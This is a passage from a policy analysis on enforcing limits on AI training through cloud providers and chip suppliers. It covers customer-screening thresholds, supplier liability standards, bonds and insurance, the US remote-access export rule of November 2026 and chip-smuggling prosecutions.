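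A high threshold is again the best reply. A thorough check costing $50,000 would add about 0.3 per cent to a $17.6 million contract, but would be absurd for a customer paying $20 a month. A small provider would still need trained staff before its first large customer arrived. The 2024 proposal offered some help by scaling the duty to each provider's size and letting resellers adopt their supplier's programme.

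BSA, a trade association for software companies, suggested requiring training reports only for very large amounts of computing, such as 10^26 FLOP. At the rates used above, a run that size would take about 32,500 H100s for ninety days, which hardly any small provider could supply. But the invented company's run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times smaller, so it would not be reported. A threshold high enough to spare small providers can easily be too high to enforce the agreement's limit.

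The objection that know-your-customer checks are ineffective applies more to ordinary hackers than to AI developers. A hacker needs a few cheap servers and can open another account under a stolen name within minutes. A developer that wants thousands of connected accelerators has to find one of the few firms that have them, negotiate a contract and pay millions of dollars, so the provider has far more chances to notice a false identity.

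Finally, customers might switch to providers based in other countries. Commenters in 2021 warned that restrictions on foreign customers would have this effect. Egan and Heim accept that a duty imposed only by the United States could do so over time, but they note that American firms dominate the market. Allison and Triolo put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of cloud infrastructure worldwide in 2024. The United States could also withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to adopt similar checks.

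Egan and Heim would rather begin with persuasion and eventually create a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards for banks' checks and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. An AI agreement would itself make a cloud provider's checks harder to avoid, because a customer that left one member state for another would face the same questions there. To avoid them, the customer would have to find a provider outside the agreement with 3,250 connected accelerators available.

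## Deterring small violators through their suppliers

A cloud provider will check its customers carefully only if failing to do so would cost it more than the checks. A regulator that can impose such a cost can influence small developers through their providers, even though the developers have little reason to fear a fine themselves.

### Why a fine doesn't deter a small developer

The invented company was judgment-proof because a fine could take no more than it owned. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) argues that people in this position take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm, and that they take too little care while pursuing them. The first effect matters more for an AI agreement, since its purpose is to stop an unlicensed developer from training the model at all.

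Some illustrative figures show how large the gap can be. A developer expects to gain $50 million from a forbidden model, owns $20 million and has a one in two chance of getting caught. Its expected penalty is at most

$$0.5 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$10\text{ million}$$

Raising the fine would not deter the developer, and neither would catching every violator, because the developer would lose only $20 million if caught, well short of its $50 million gain. If the regulator also confiscated whatever the model earns, the developer would have an even chance of gaining $50 million or losing $20 million, an average gain of $15 million. The regulator would have to catch more than five in seven such developers before they could expect to lose money by trying.

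### What the provider has to lose

The developer's cloud provider is in a very different position. Suppose, again for illustration, that it would make a profit of $3 million on the rental, that the authorities have a 0.3 chance of tracing the violation to it, and that it would then owe $100 million, which it can afford. Its expected loss is

$$0.3 \times \$100\text{ million} = \$30\text{ million}$$

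This is ten times the provider's profit, so the provider should refuse. The developer could ignore the same threat, but it deters the provider, which has more to lose and much less to gain.

The developer could try to buy the provider's cooperation. It would have to add at least $27 million to the price to cover the provider's expected loss. That is more than the developer owns, so it would have to offer a share of the model's future earnings. A regulator therefore has good reason to look closely at any provider that accepts shares from a small customer.

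This calculation assumes that the provider knows what the customer is doing. If it only suspects a violation, its expected loss is the liability multiplied by the probability that the customer is a violator. A liability of $100 million would lead it to refuse anyone it thought more than 10 per cent likely to be a violator, including many honest customers. At $20 million, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. The largest fine a provider can pay is therefore not necessarily the best one.

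A provider's refusal also has the advantage of coming before the harm, unlike a fine. A fine deters only developers who expect to pay it, so founders who are sure they won't be caught will go ahead. A refusal stops them whatever they believe, as long as they can't get a cluster elsewhere.

Unlike a company set up for a single training run, a provider also expects to deal with the regulator for years and has future business to protect. The regulator can begin with a warning, inspect more often if the provider ignores it, and eventually suspend the provider's right to rent out accelerators. A provider earning $40 million a year from these rentals would have little reason to risk that business for a $3 million contract.

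Providers are also easier to supervise because there are fewer of them. A regulator with capacity for 200 inspections a year could inspect each of 20 providers ten times a year, but each of 2,000 customers only once a decade. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald favour checks by private firms because the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and private checks can expand without a large increase in government staff.

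### Many providers or several checks

All this leverage depends on the customer's having nowhere else to go. In the earlier example of ten providers that each catch a violator nine times in ten, a violator that can try all of them succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. In general, if each of *n* providers catches a violator with probability *c*, the violator's chance of success is

$$1 - c^{n}$$

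To bring that chance down to 10 per cent with ten providers, each would have to catch about 99 violators in 100.

The arithmetic is much kinder to the regulator when the violator must pass several checks in sequence. Suppose that a developer wants to build its own cluster and needs a chip distributor, a data-centre operator and a bank, each of which catches only half of all violators. The developer gets through all three with probability

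$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$

or 12.5 per cent of the time. Three mediocre checks in a row therefore stop more violators than ten good providers that a violator can try one by one. But the developer must not be able to start again. If it could make ten fresh attempts at the whole sequence under new names, its chance of success would rise to about 74 per cent.

Both results assume that the checks are independent, meaning that one supplier's success or failure has no bearing on another's. Real checks often fail together. If every supplier uses the same screening software, a front company that gets past one will probably get past them all. The table compares independent checks with the extreme case in which all suppliers make the same mistakes.

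| Illustrative case | Violator's success if checks are independent | Violator's success if all make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten providers, each catching 90 per cent, and one lapse is enough | 65 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Three checks in sequence, each catching 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 50 per cent |

Shared screening methods make evasion harder when a violator can choose among suppliers, but easier when it must pass several checks. A regulator might therefore reasonably want all cloud providers to screen customers against the same list, while banks and data-centre operators look for different warning signs.

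Gatekeepers can also check less carefully because they rely on one another. A bank might approve a payment because it assumes the cloud provider has already checked the customer, while the provider trusts the customer because they have a bank account. Three checks then give only as much protection as one or two. To close such gaps, *Multiple Gatekeepers* suggests reforms that would compel gatekeepers to cooperate.

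Violators also learn from refusals. A front company that is refused because it employs no biologists can hire one before it approaches the next provider. If the chance of catching it falls from 90 per cent to 80 and then 70 over three attempts, it has about a 50 per cent chance of getting through at least once, compared with 27 per cent if the rate had stayed at 90.

The average catch rate can also be high even when one provider is weak. If nine providers each catch 99 per cent of violators and a tenth catches 9 per cent, the average is 90 per cent. Yet a violator that can try all ten succeeds about 92 per cent of the time, nearly always through the weak one. Inspectors would therefore do more good by improving the worst provider than by slightly improving the best ones.

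Reporting refusals would make shopping around riskier. Suppose that each of the ten original providers reports every violator it turns away, and that the regulator stops the violator after one refusal in three. The violator's chance of success then falls from 65 per cent to about 25, even though the providers are no better at spotting violators, because the regulator may stop the violator before it can try another provider.

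### Suppliers that cannot pay

The weakest provider may well be one with little to lose. If the developer that expects to gain $50 million approaches a small cloud provider with $2 million in assets, the provider still stands to make a $3 million profit on the rental. Its expected loss is at most $600,000, or $1.5 million if the regulator could also seize the profit. Like its customer, the provider is judgment-proof, so the $100 million liability does not affect its decision.

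A small cloud provider may have few assets for a regulator to take, even if it has a warehouse full of accelerators. If it bought the chips with a loan secured on them, the lender normally has first claim to them in a bankruptcy. A government could require the penalty to be paid before the loan. Lenders would then have a reason to ask how a provider checks its customers before lending to it, though they would also charge honest providers more.

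A simpler remedy is to excuse a cloud from liability if it has carried out the required checks. Shavell showed that such a rule can lead people to take care even when they own less than the harm they might cause. Suppose the checks would cost the small cloud $90,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of paying a ruinous fine from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If it is liable either way, the checks save it 4 per cent of its $2 million, or $80,000, so it skips them. If the checks excuse it completely, they save it $100,000 and become worthwhile. But this rule doesn't help with a cloud that has almost no assets, and it works only if the regulator can tell whether a cloud really made the checks.

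The government could instead require every provider to have enough money at stake to deter violations. In the example, the small cloud would need more than $10 million at stake for an expected loss of 30 per cent to exceed its $3 million profit. It could show that it had the money or post a bond, which it would forfeit if it broke the rules. If a specialist company guaranteed a $10 million bond for 3 per cent a year, the cloud would pay $300,000 a year. A cloud that rents out a thousand accelerators around the clock at $2.50 an hour each takes in about $22 million a year, so it could probably afford the fee. A cloud a tenth of that size would struggle to pay it, but it also couldn't supply such a large training run.

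A requirement of this kind excludes some useful firms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that the best minimum is lower than the harm a firm might cause, because a higher one shuts out too many useful firms with few assets. For cloud providers, it would make sense to scale the bond with the number of connected accelerators, so that a firm renting out eight chips for student projects would post little or nothing.

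A government can weaken a bond requirement by lowering the amount. The US Department of the Interior announced that it would cut the bond for oil drilling on federal land from $500,000 to $25,000 to encourage exploration, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*. Plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000, so the lower bond would barely pay for one of the cheapest. A government that wanted more data centres could similarly cut the bond for cloud providers while still requiring them to post one.

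### Insurance

Compulsory insurance is less of a burden on a small firm than having to set aside the whole sum, because the firm pays only a premium. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million in harm, so he expects to lose only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can see how careful he is, it will also lower his premium when he reduces the risk.

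Texas has tried this with oil and gas drillers. Since 2001, the state has required them to insure against damage that exceeds their own assets. Using administrative records, Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large drillers' violations of water-protection rules did not change meaningfully, while the small drillers with the worst records left the market. We would expect this pattern if the small firms had been taking risks they couldn't pay for.

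The result is encouraging for small clouds, but insurers would know much less about them than about drillers. Insurers in Texas could look at a driller's safety record, whereas nobody has a record of claims for unlicensed training runs. If an insurer can't observe how carefully a cloud screens its customers, full cover would remove the cloud's reason to screen them. The insurer could make the cloud pay the first $1 million, or test its screening by sending someone to pose as a suspicious customer. Lawmakers would also have to allow the policies, because the law forbids insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties. A bond avoids this problem because the cloud normally has to repay the guarantor.

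Large firms can also get around such rules by passing their liabilities to smaller ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that drillers often transfer their least productive wells to firms with lower revenue. *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026) reports that transferred wells in four states were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged. Some sales may have happened because the buyer had lower operating costs, rather than to avoid liability. A hyperscaler could similarly sell its older accelerators to a poorly funded cloud provider, or send it customers whose answers looked doubtful. The law could require the seller to confirm that the buyer has a bond or insurance before handing over the chips.

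### Licences and liability further up the chain

A licence to rent out large clusters gives even a firm with no other assets something to lose. A regulator can suspend the licence without having to collect a fine, and can refuse a new one to directors whose last company broke the rules. The threat is weak against an owner who already plans to close the business. That owner may earn more from one forbidden rental than from keeping the licence, so a bond is a useful addition.

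The government could also make a larger supplier liable for the small cloud's failures. Shavell argued that extending liability to another party reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control the person causing the harm. A hyperscaler that rents clusters to a reseller meets both conditions because it runs the machines and can disconnect them. The hyperscaler could demand the names of the reseller's large customers before supplying chips.

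A chip designer has the assets but much less control, so making it liable for every forbidden run in a small cloud's data centre would mostly raise chip prices or lead it to stop selling to small clouds. The designer could more easily verify that the buyer has a licence and a bond. In the United States, Avellar and Grunewald note, the Bureau of Industry and Security can already attach conditions about cloud services to its export licences for AI chips, so it could make a bond a licence condition for foreign buyers.

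All these remedies would probably leave fewer small clouds. That would help enforcement. If the number of providers fell from ten to five and each still caught 90 per cent of violators, the chance of success for a violator who tried every provider would fall from 65 per cent to 41. But independent developers would also depend more on hyperscalers, some of which compete with them.

### Why the leverage shrinks with larger developers

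Liability that deters a provider from taking a $3 million profit may not deter it from serving its main client. Suppose that a provider has $5 billion in assets and makes $2 billion a year from one developer. If the chance that the authorities trace a violation to it is still 0.3, its expected loss is at most $1.5 billion (0.3 × $5 billion), so it makes more by serving the developer than by refusing. The provider is then judgment-proof in relation to this client, despite its assets.

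Coffee proposes capping a provider's liability at a multiple of its revenue from the client, which keeps the penalty in proportion to the temptation only while the provider can pay. If the developer pays $8 billion a year and the multiple is three, the cap is $24 billion, nearly five times what the provider owns. A limit on the provider's dependence on any single client would do more good, but it would be hard to impose on a company that built its data centres for that client.

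A large developer can also negotiate with several providers at once or build its own capacity, so one provider's refusal may only delay it. The delay could still help if the regulator uses it to intervene.

The case for going through the supplier is weaker for a large developer, because it can pay a large fine. Suppose it has $60 billion in assets and expects to gain $20 billion from a forbidden model. If the regulator catches one in four such violations, the expected penalty is at most $15 billion, and the developer may still take the risk. If the provider's usage records and reports raised the chance of detection to one in two, the expected penalty could reach $30 billion. If it reports honestly, the provider could then help deter its largest client without having to turn it away.

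## How much a supplier must know before it is liable

The provider in the earlier examples owed $100 million whenever the authorities traced a violation to it. Under most real laws, its liability would also depend on what it knew about the customer or what it would have learned by checking. A stricter standard makes providers refuse more violators, but also more honest customers.

### Six standards applied to one rental

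Suppose the invented company asks a cloud provider for the thousand accelerators it needs and says it wants to simulate proteins. The company registered six weeks ago, employs no biologists and offers to pay the full $1.8 million in advance. The provider accepts, and the company trains its unlicensed model.

If the law requires intent to assist, the provider is liable only if it wanted the violation to succeed. Its aim is to collect rental fees, so it will nearly always avoid liability. A court might infer intent if the provider charged triple the usual price to keep quiet.

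Under an actual-knowledge standard, the provider is liable if one of its managers knew about the model, for example because the customer mentioned it in an email. The standard gives the provider a reason not to find out, much as the Prodigy ruling gave online services a reason not to screen their message boards.

The law can weaken that incentive by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. The provider would then be liable if a manager noticed that the company had no biologists, concluded that its story was probably false and decided not to ask, but not if the manager never read the application.

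A supplier is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable firm would, regardless of what its staff noticed. A negligence standard would therefore cover a manager who never read the application. But courts decide what was reasonable after the fact, and their decisions are hard to predict in an industry with few settled practices.

Strict liability holds the provider liable for any violation on its machines, even if it checked carefully and the customer deceived it with forged records. A government can soften this by excusing a provider that made a prescribed set of checks. This is close to a negligence standard, except that the regulator lists the checks in advance and the provider has to prove that it made them. The defence should fail if the provider learned of the violation some other way.

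| Standard | The customer told the manager | The manager guessed and avoided asking | Nobody checked or noticed | The provider checked and the customer deceived it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to assist | Rarely liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Actual knowledge | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Awareness of a high probability | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
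| Negligence | Liable | Liable | Usually liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability with a defence for checks | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

The lenient standards are also harder to enforce, because the regulator needs emails or a witness to prove what a manager believed. It can prove that the provider skipped a required check just by asking for the record of the check.

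### The honest customers a provider refuses

With the earlier figures of a $3 million profit, a 0.3 chance of tracing and a $100 million liability, a strictly liable provider refuses any customer it thinks is more than 10 per cent likely to be a violator. Among customers just over this threshold, it turns away on average nine honest ones for each violator. Doubling the liability to $200 million would lower the threshold to 5 per cent and raise the ratio to nineteen to one.

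Most refusals are not at the margin, so the overall ratio of honest customers to violators among those refused is lower. Suppose 1,000 customers apply. The provider thinks 800 are ordinary, each with a 0.25 per cent chance of being a violator, 150 are unusual, with a 12 per cent chance, and 50 look suspicious, with a 60 per cent chance. If these estimates are right, the three groups contain 2, 18 and 30 violators. With a liability of $20 million, the provider refuses customers whose chance of being a violator is above 50 per cent, so it turns away only the suspicious group, which has 30 violators and 20 honest customers. With a liability of $100 million, it also refuses the unusual group, which adds 18 violators and 132 honest customers.

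If a provider refuses ten customers who each have a 10 per cent chance of being violators, it will on average turn away nine innocent customers to prevent one violation. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a violation does. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs society $5 million in lost work. The nine wrongful refusals then cost $45 million, which equals the harm prevented if a violation does $45 million of harm. If a violation does $1 billion of harm, the provider ought to refuse even customers it thinks are much less likely to be violators.

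A good check can reduce the number of honest customers who are refused. Suppose a check costs $50,000 per customer, detects four in five violators and wrongly fails one in twenty honest customers. The provider would then check the unusual group instead of refusing everyone in it, because a customer who passes is less than 3 per cent likely to be a violator. About 7 honest customers in that group would lose their clusters instead of 132.

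Under strict liability, the check doesn't help the suspicious group. Of its 50 members, 25 would pass, but 6 of those (24 per cent) would be violators, so the provider would still refuse the whole group. If providers that checked properly had a defence, the provider could accept those 25 without fear of a penalty. This would spare 19 honest customers from refusal but let 6 violators through, which may do more harm than good if the violations are dangerous enough.

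A provider that is liable only when it is aware of a high probability of a violation would probably accept everyone in the unusual group without checking them, since few courts would call 12 per cent a high probability. It would turn away few honest customers, but 18 violators in that group would get their clusters.

### What American courts expect of an ordinary supplier

American courts are lenient towards suppliers when no statute gives them a specific duty to check. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and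 the companies had treated the group much like their other users.

A cloud provider could defend itself in the same way. It may know that a few of its thousands of customers probably break the rules, but not which ones.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to a chip designer's position. Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Supreme Court was again unanimous in rejecting the claim. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with, and failing to police independent dealers rarely counts as aiding and abetting. A chip designer that knew some resellers were dishonest, but not which shipments they diverted, could make much the same argument.

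In *Taamneh* the Court said a supplier might still be liable if it sells something dangerous or deals with a wrongdoer in an unusual way. It cited a 1943 case about a drug wholesaler that mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. A request for a thousand accelerators from a dozen people might look similarly out of proportion.

The Court also observed that the relatives had identified no separate legal duty to remove the terrorists. A legislature can create such a duty, as Congress did for banks. An AI agreement would need member states to make skipping the checks an offence in itself, because most suppliers that merely didn't care would not be liable under the general law on aiding and abetting.

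### When a buyer resells the chips

US export controls are stricter than this baseline. A company that ships a controlled chip abroad without a required licence can owe a civil penalty even for an innocent mistake, though a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Its responsibility for what later happens to the chip generally depends on knowledge. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell, finance, move or service an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur.

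The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignored the facts or avoided learning them.

Suppose an American server builder sells a thousand accelerators to a distributor in Japan, which resells them to a buyer in China without a licence. If nothing about the order looked wrong, the builder is not liable for the resale. If the distributor had refused to say where the machines were going, the builder should have resolved that red flag before shipping. If the builder learns six months later that the machines are in Shenzhen, it must stop repairing them and providing software updates, or it will commit a violation of its own.

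The weakness of this rule is that a seller can avoid red flags by asking few questions. BIS has long advised exporters not to blind themselves to information that reaches them in the normal course of business. But it also says they needn't inquire into or verify what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires it. A seller could therefore accept a distributor with a plausible story and a clean record without ever asking about the distributor's customers.

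Rentals made this problem worse, because a customer could use the chips without receiving them. In May 2025, BIS identified a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence: supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that would train models for Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A supplier that saw no sign of either use could still reasonably think the rental was lawful.

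### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule keeps the knowledge standard but requires suppliers to do much more before they can claim they did not know.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

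A chip's total processing performance, or TPP, is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an Nvidia H100 at 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold, compared with 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

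Suppose a Norwegian data centre rents 800 H100s to the British subsidiary of a Chinese company and wants to buy more chips from an American server builder. The 800 chips add up to about 12.7 million TPP, so the server builder needs a licence if it knows about the rental. The data centre couldn't avoid the rule by moving half the chips to Finland if the two sites worked as one system, because BIS counts such "linked data centers" together, even when only a digital network connects them.

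The threshold measures cluster size, not total computation, so it would poorly suit a limit on training. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s for a year, stay below the threshold, and perform about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. It could also rent 700 from each of several unconnected operators.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS did not clearly settle whether an operator that rents to several restricted companies must add their shares together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the Norwegian data centre, its supplier can't be sure whether it needs a licence.

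### Asking about the customer's customers

The server builder must now ask the Norwegian data centre how it checks its own customers, and must be able to give BIS the answers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The server builder and the data centre therefore both have to look into the British subsidiary, although only the data centre deals with it.

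Computing also counts towards the threshold if an unrestricted customer uses it to train models for a restricted company or to supply models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a French software firm rented the 800 chips to build a model for a Chinese retailer, looking up the French firm's owners would not reveal the problem, and someone would have to ask whom the model was for.

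If the data centre refuses to answer or can't provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag that it must resolve before shipping. If it ships without doing so, BIS presumes that it knew about a forbidden use. A lack of information now counts against the supplier, which could previously cite it as evidence of innocence.

In practice, this moves the standard towards strict liability with a defence for proper checks. A supplier that obtains convincing records and resolves every warning sign has a good argument that it lacked knowledge, even if the records turn out to be false. That argument is much weaker for a supplier that never asked. But BIS requires "sufficient information" without listing everything that would be sufficient, so even a careful supplier can't be certain it will avoid liability.

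The presumption will probably lead to some wrongful refusals. A data centre might stay silent because it is hiding a Chinese customer or because it has promised its customers confidentiality. Suppose 20 data centres refuse to answer and 4 are hiding Chinese customers. A supplier that can't tell them apart has to refuse all 20 or apply for licences, so the 16 honest data centres wait or go without chips. An independent auditor could reduce these refusals and delays by examining the customer lists and telling the supplier only whether they include restricted companies, if BIS accepted that as enough.

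BIS went further for five countries and dropped the knowledge requirement. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Even an honest Malaysian cloud provider must therefore wait for its supplier to get a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia can be exempt.

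### When a data centre changes its customers

A supplier can check a data centre's customers before it ships the chips, but the data centre may have different customers a month later. The rule deals with this by treating a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a new transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same rack under the same owner. If the Norwegian data centre had no restricted customers when it bought its chips and later wants to rent 800 of them to the Chinese company's subsidiary, it needs its own licence first.

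As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, this duty applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. An operator that bought the chips second-hand would therefore have the duty even if it had never dealt with an American exporter. Foreign data centres run by American companies have the same duty.

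Suppliers must notify the recipients of unlicensed shipments that the firm changing the use needs the licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier that ships lawfully and gives this notice therefore isn't automatically responsible for what the operator does afterwards, and the operator takes over as gatekeeper.

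The operator will need help from its customers, because it can't see whom the French software firm is building a model for. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to forbid restricted use and resale in their contracts, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or drop a customer. It also advises lenders to check for export-control problems before financing a data centre. If lenders follow this advice, an operator that checks its customers badly may find it harder to borrow as well as to buy chips.

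Data centres that already served restricted companies on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may face export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at 17 February 2027 and note that an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. If BIS is slow to decide, an operator that applied on the first day could still have to cut off its customer.

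The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. An operator can rent chips to a restricted online retailer for this purpose, but the system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten warns that BIS's explanation of the rule seems to contradict the exception for existing services, because it suggests that their operators also need a licence after 90 days.

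### Computing power rented inside the United States

The rule does not restrict rentals from data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that it governs exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not left the United States. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 800 H100s in Norway would not need one under this rule to rent them in Virginia.

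The gap is easier to defend as export control than as a way to limit training. American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia, seize its records and order it to stop, but they have less power over one in Norway. Those powers do not help if the provider has no duty to identify its customer, and the American proposal of 2024 never became binding. An AI agreement could not leave the same gap, because its other members would see American companies policing rentals everywhere except at home.

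### Disputes over the rule

The most basic dispute is whether BIS has the legal power to regulate rentals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on exporting, re-exporting and transferring items. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had the power.

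BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". That argument is strong for suppliers, since export licences have long depended on what the buyer plans to do with an item. It is weaker for the Norwegian operator, whose chips don't move when it accepts a new customer. BIS's authority over that operator depends on treating a change of customer as a transfer.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. In May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed that the requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. In November it added that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips. On this reading,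 it also covers a restricted company that buys the chips for someone else's data centre, or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power.

The 2023 requirement and the new one can therefore apply to different rentals. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips total less than 12 million TPP, but the company is the data centre's main user, so only the 2023 requirement applies. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same company, only the new requirement applies, because the rented chips exceed 12 million TPP but the company is not the main user.

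BIS tells companies to report themselves if they broke the 2023 requirement as it now interprets it. Several law firms doubt that interpretation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. These firms advise companies that may have to pay penalties, so they have some reason to favour the narrower interpretation. But BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing makes their doubts hard to dismiss.

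Penalties for past rentals would do little to deter suppliers who thought at the time that the rentals were lawful. The penalties might also make suppliers refuse any future customer whose position was unclear, in case BIS later adopted a stricter reading.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have challenged the rule in court, and BIS did not appear to have amended it. A direct challenge would be difficult because the 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual court review of regulations. A company could still try to dispute BIS's authority when defending itself against a penalty.

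### The presumption for chip foundries

BIS had already placed a presumption on other gatekeepers, namely foundries and the firms that package and test chips. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), they must presume that certain advanced chips they make for outside designers are restricted data-centre chips, which often need a licence. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes the presumption as rebuttable and states that firms had to comply from 31 January 2025.

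BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve designers that BIS has approved, designers that count as authorised under published criteria, and approved packaging companies. For example, a packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so a chip below that limit is unlikely to match it.

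A foundry or packaging company is well placed to check the facts it needs to rebut the presumption, because it handles the chip and can estimate its transistor count from the design. A server builder has a harder task because the facts it needs are in the data centre's customer records, which the data centre may not share. The foundry presumption should therefore cause fewer wrongful refusals per order. However, it applies to every chip of the relevant kind, while the data-centre presumption applies only when a buyer's answers are inadequate.

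In November 2026, BIS made the foundry presumption harder to overcome. According to National Law Review, confirming a chip's characteristics is no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of many listed countries, including China and the five countries with a high risk of diversion. The designer must generally be approved or authorised as well. Holland & Knight warn that designers with headquarters in Israel can't count as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. An Israeli company with a harmless chip could lose access to its foundry while it waits for BIS approval.

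An AI agreement could use a similar presumption for large clusters. A provider would have to presume that anyone renting more than a set number of connected accelerators planned to exceed the training limit, unless the customer was on the regulator's register of licensed developers. The invented company would not be on the register, so the provider would have to refuse it and would not need to judge whether its story about proteins was true. A university that really was simulating proteins would not be on the register either, so it would need a quick way to rebut the presumption, such as a declaration that an auditor could verify within a few days.

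## What the enforcement of chip export controls shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and firms that sell these chips risk penalties if they knowingly supply someone who will divert them. This is the industry's longest-running test of gatekeeper liability. Export controls differ from an AI agreement in two ways. They govern who gets chips, regardless of what the recipient trains, and the United States enforces them against a rival's developers instead of its own.

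Courts have resolved a few chip export cases, but prosecutors have yet to prove their larger accusations, and much of what is known about Nvidia's response comes from anonymous sources.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a group of prosecutions called Operation Gatekeeper. Of these, prosecutors have proved the case against Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global. Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators, using false shipping papers. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

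Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. Covering Katy News reported that he had agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, but it is unclear whether the court has sentenced him yet. In a separate California case, a Chinese national received a sentence of a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

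Operation Gatekeeper also led to charges against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates got chips through intermediaries who gave false destinations, and that Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, helped arrange inspections of the disguised goods. In December 2025, both men were in custody awaiting further proceedings, and they are presumed innocent.

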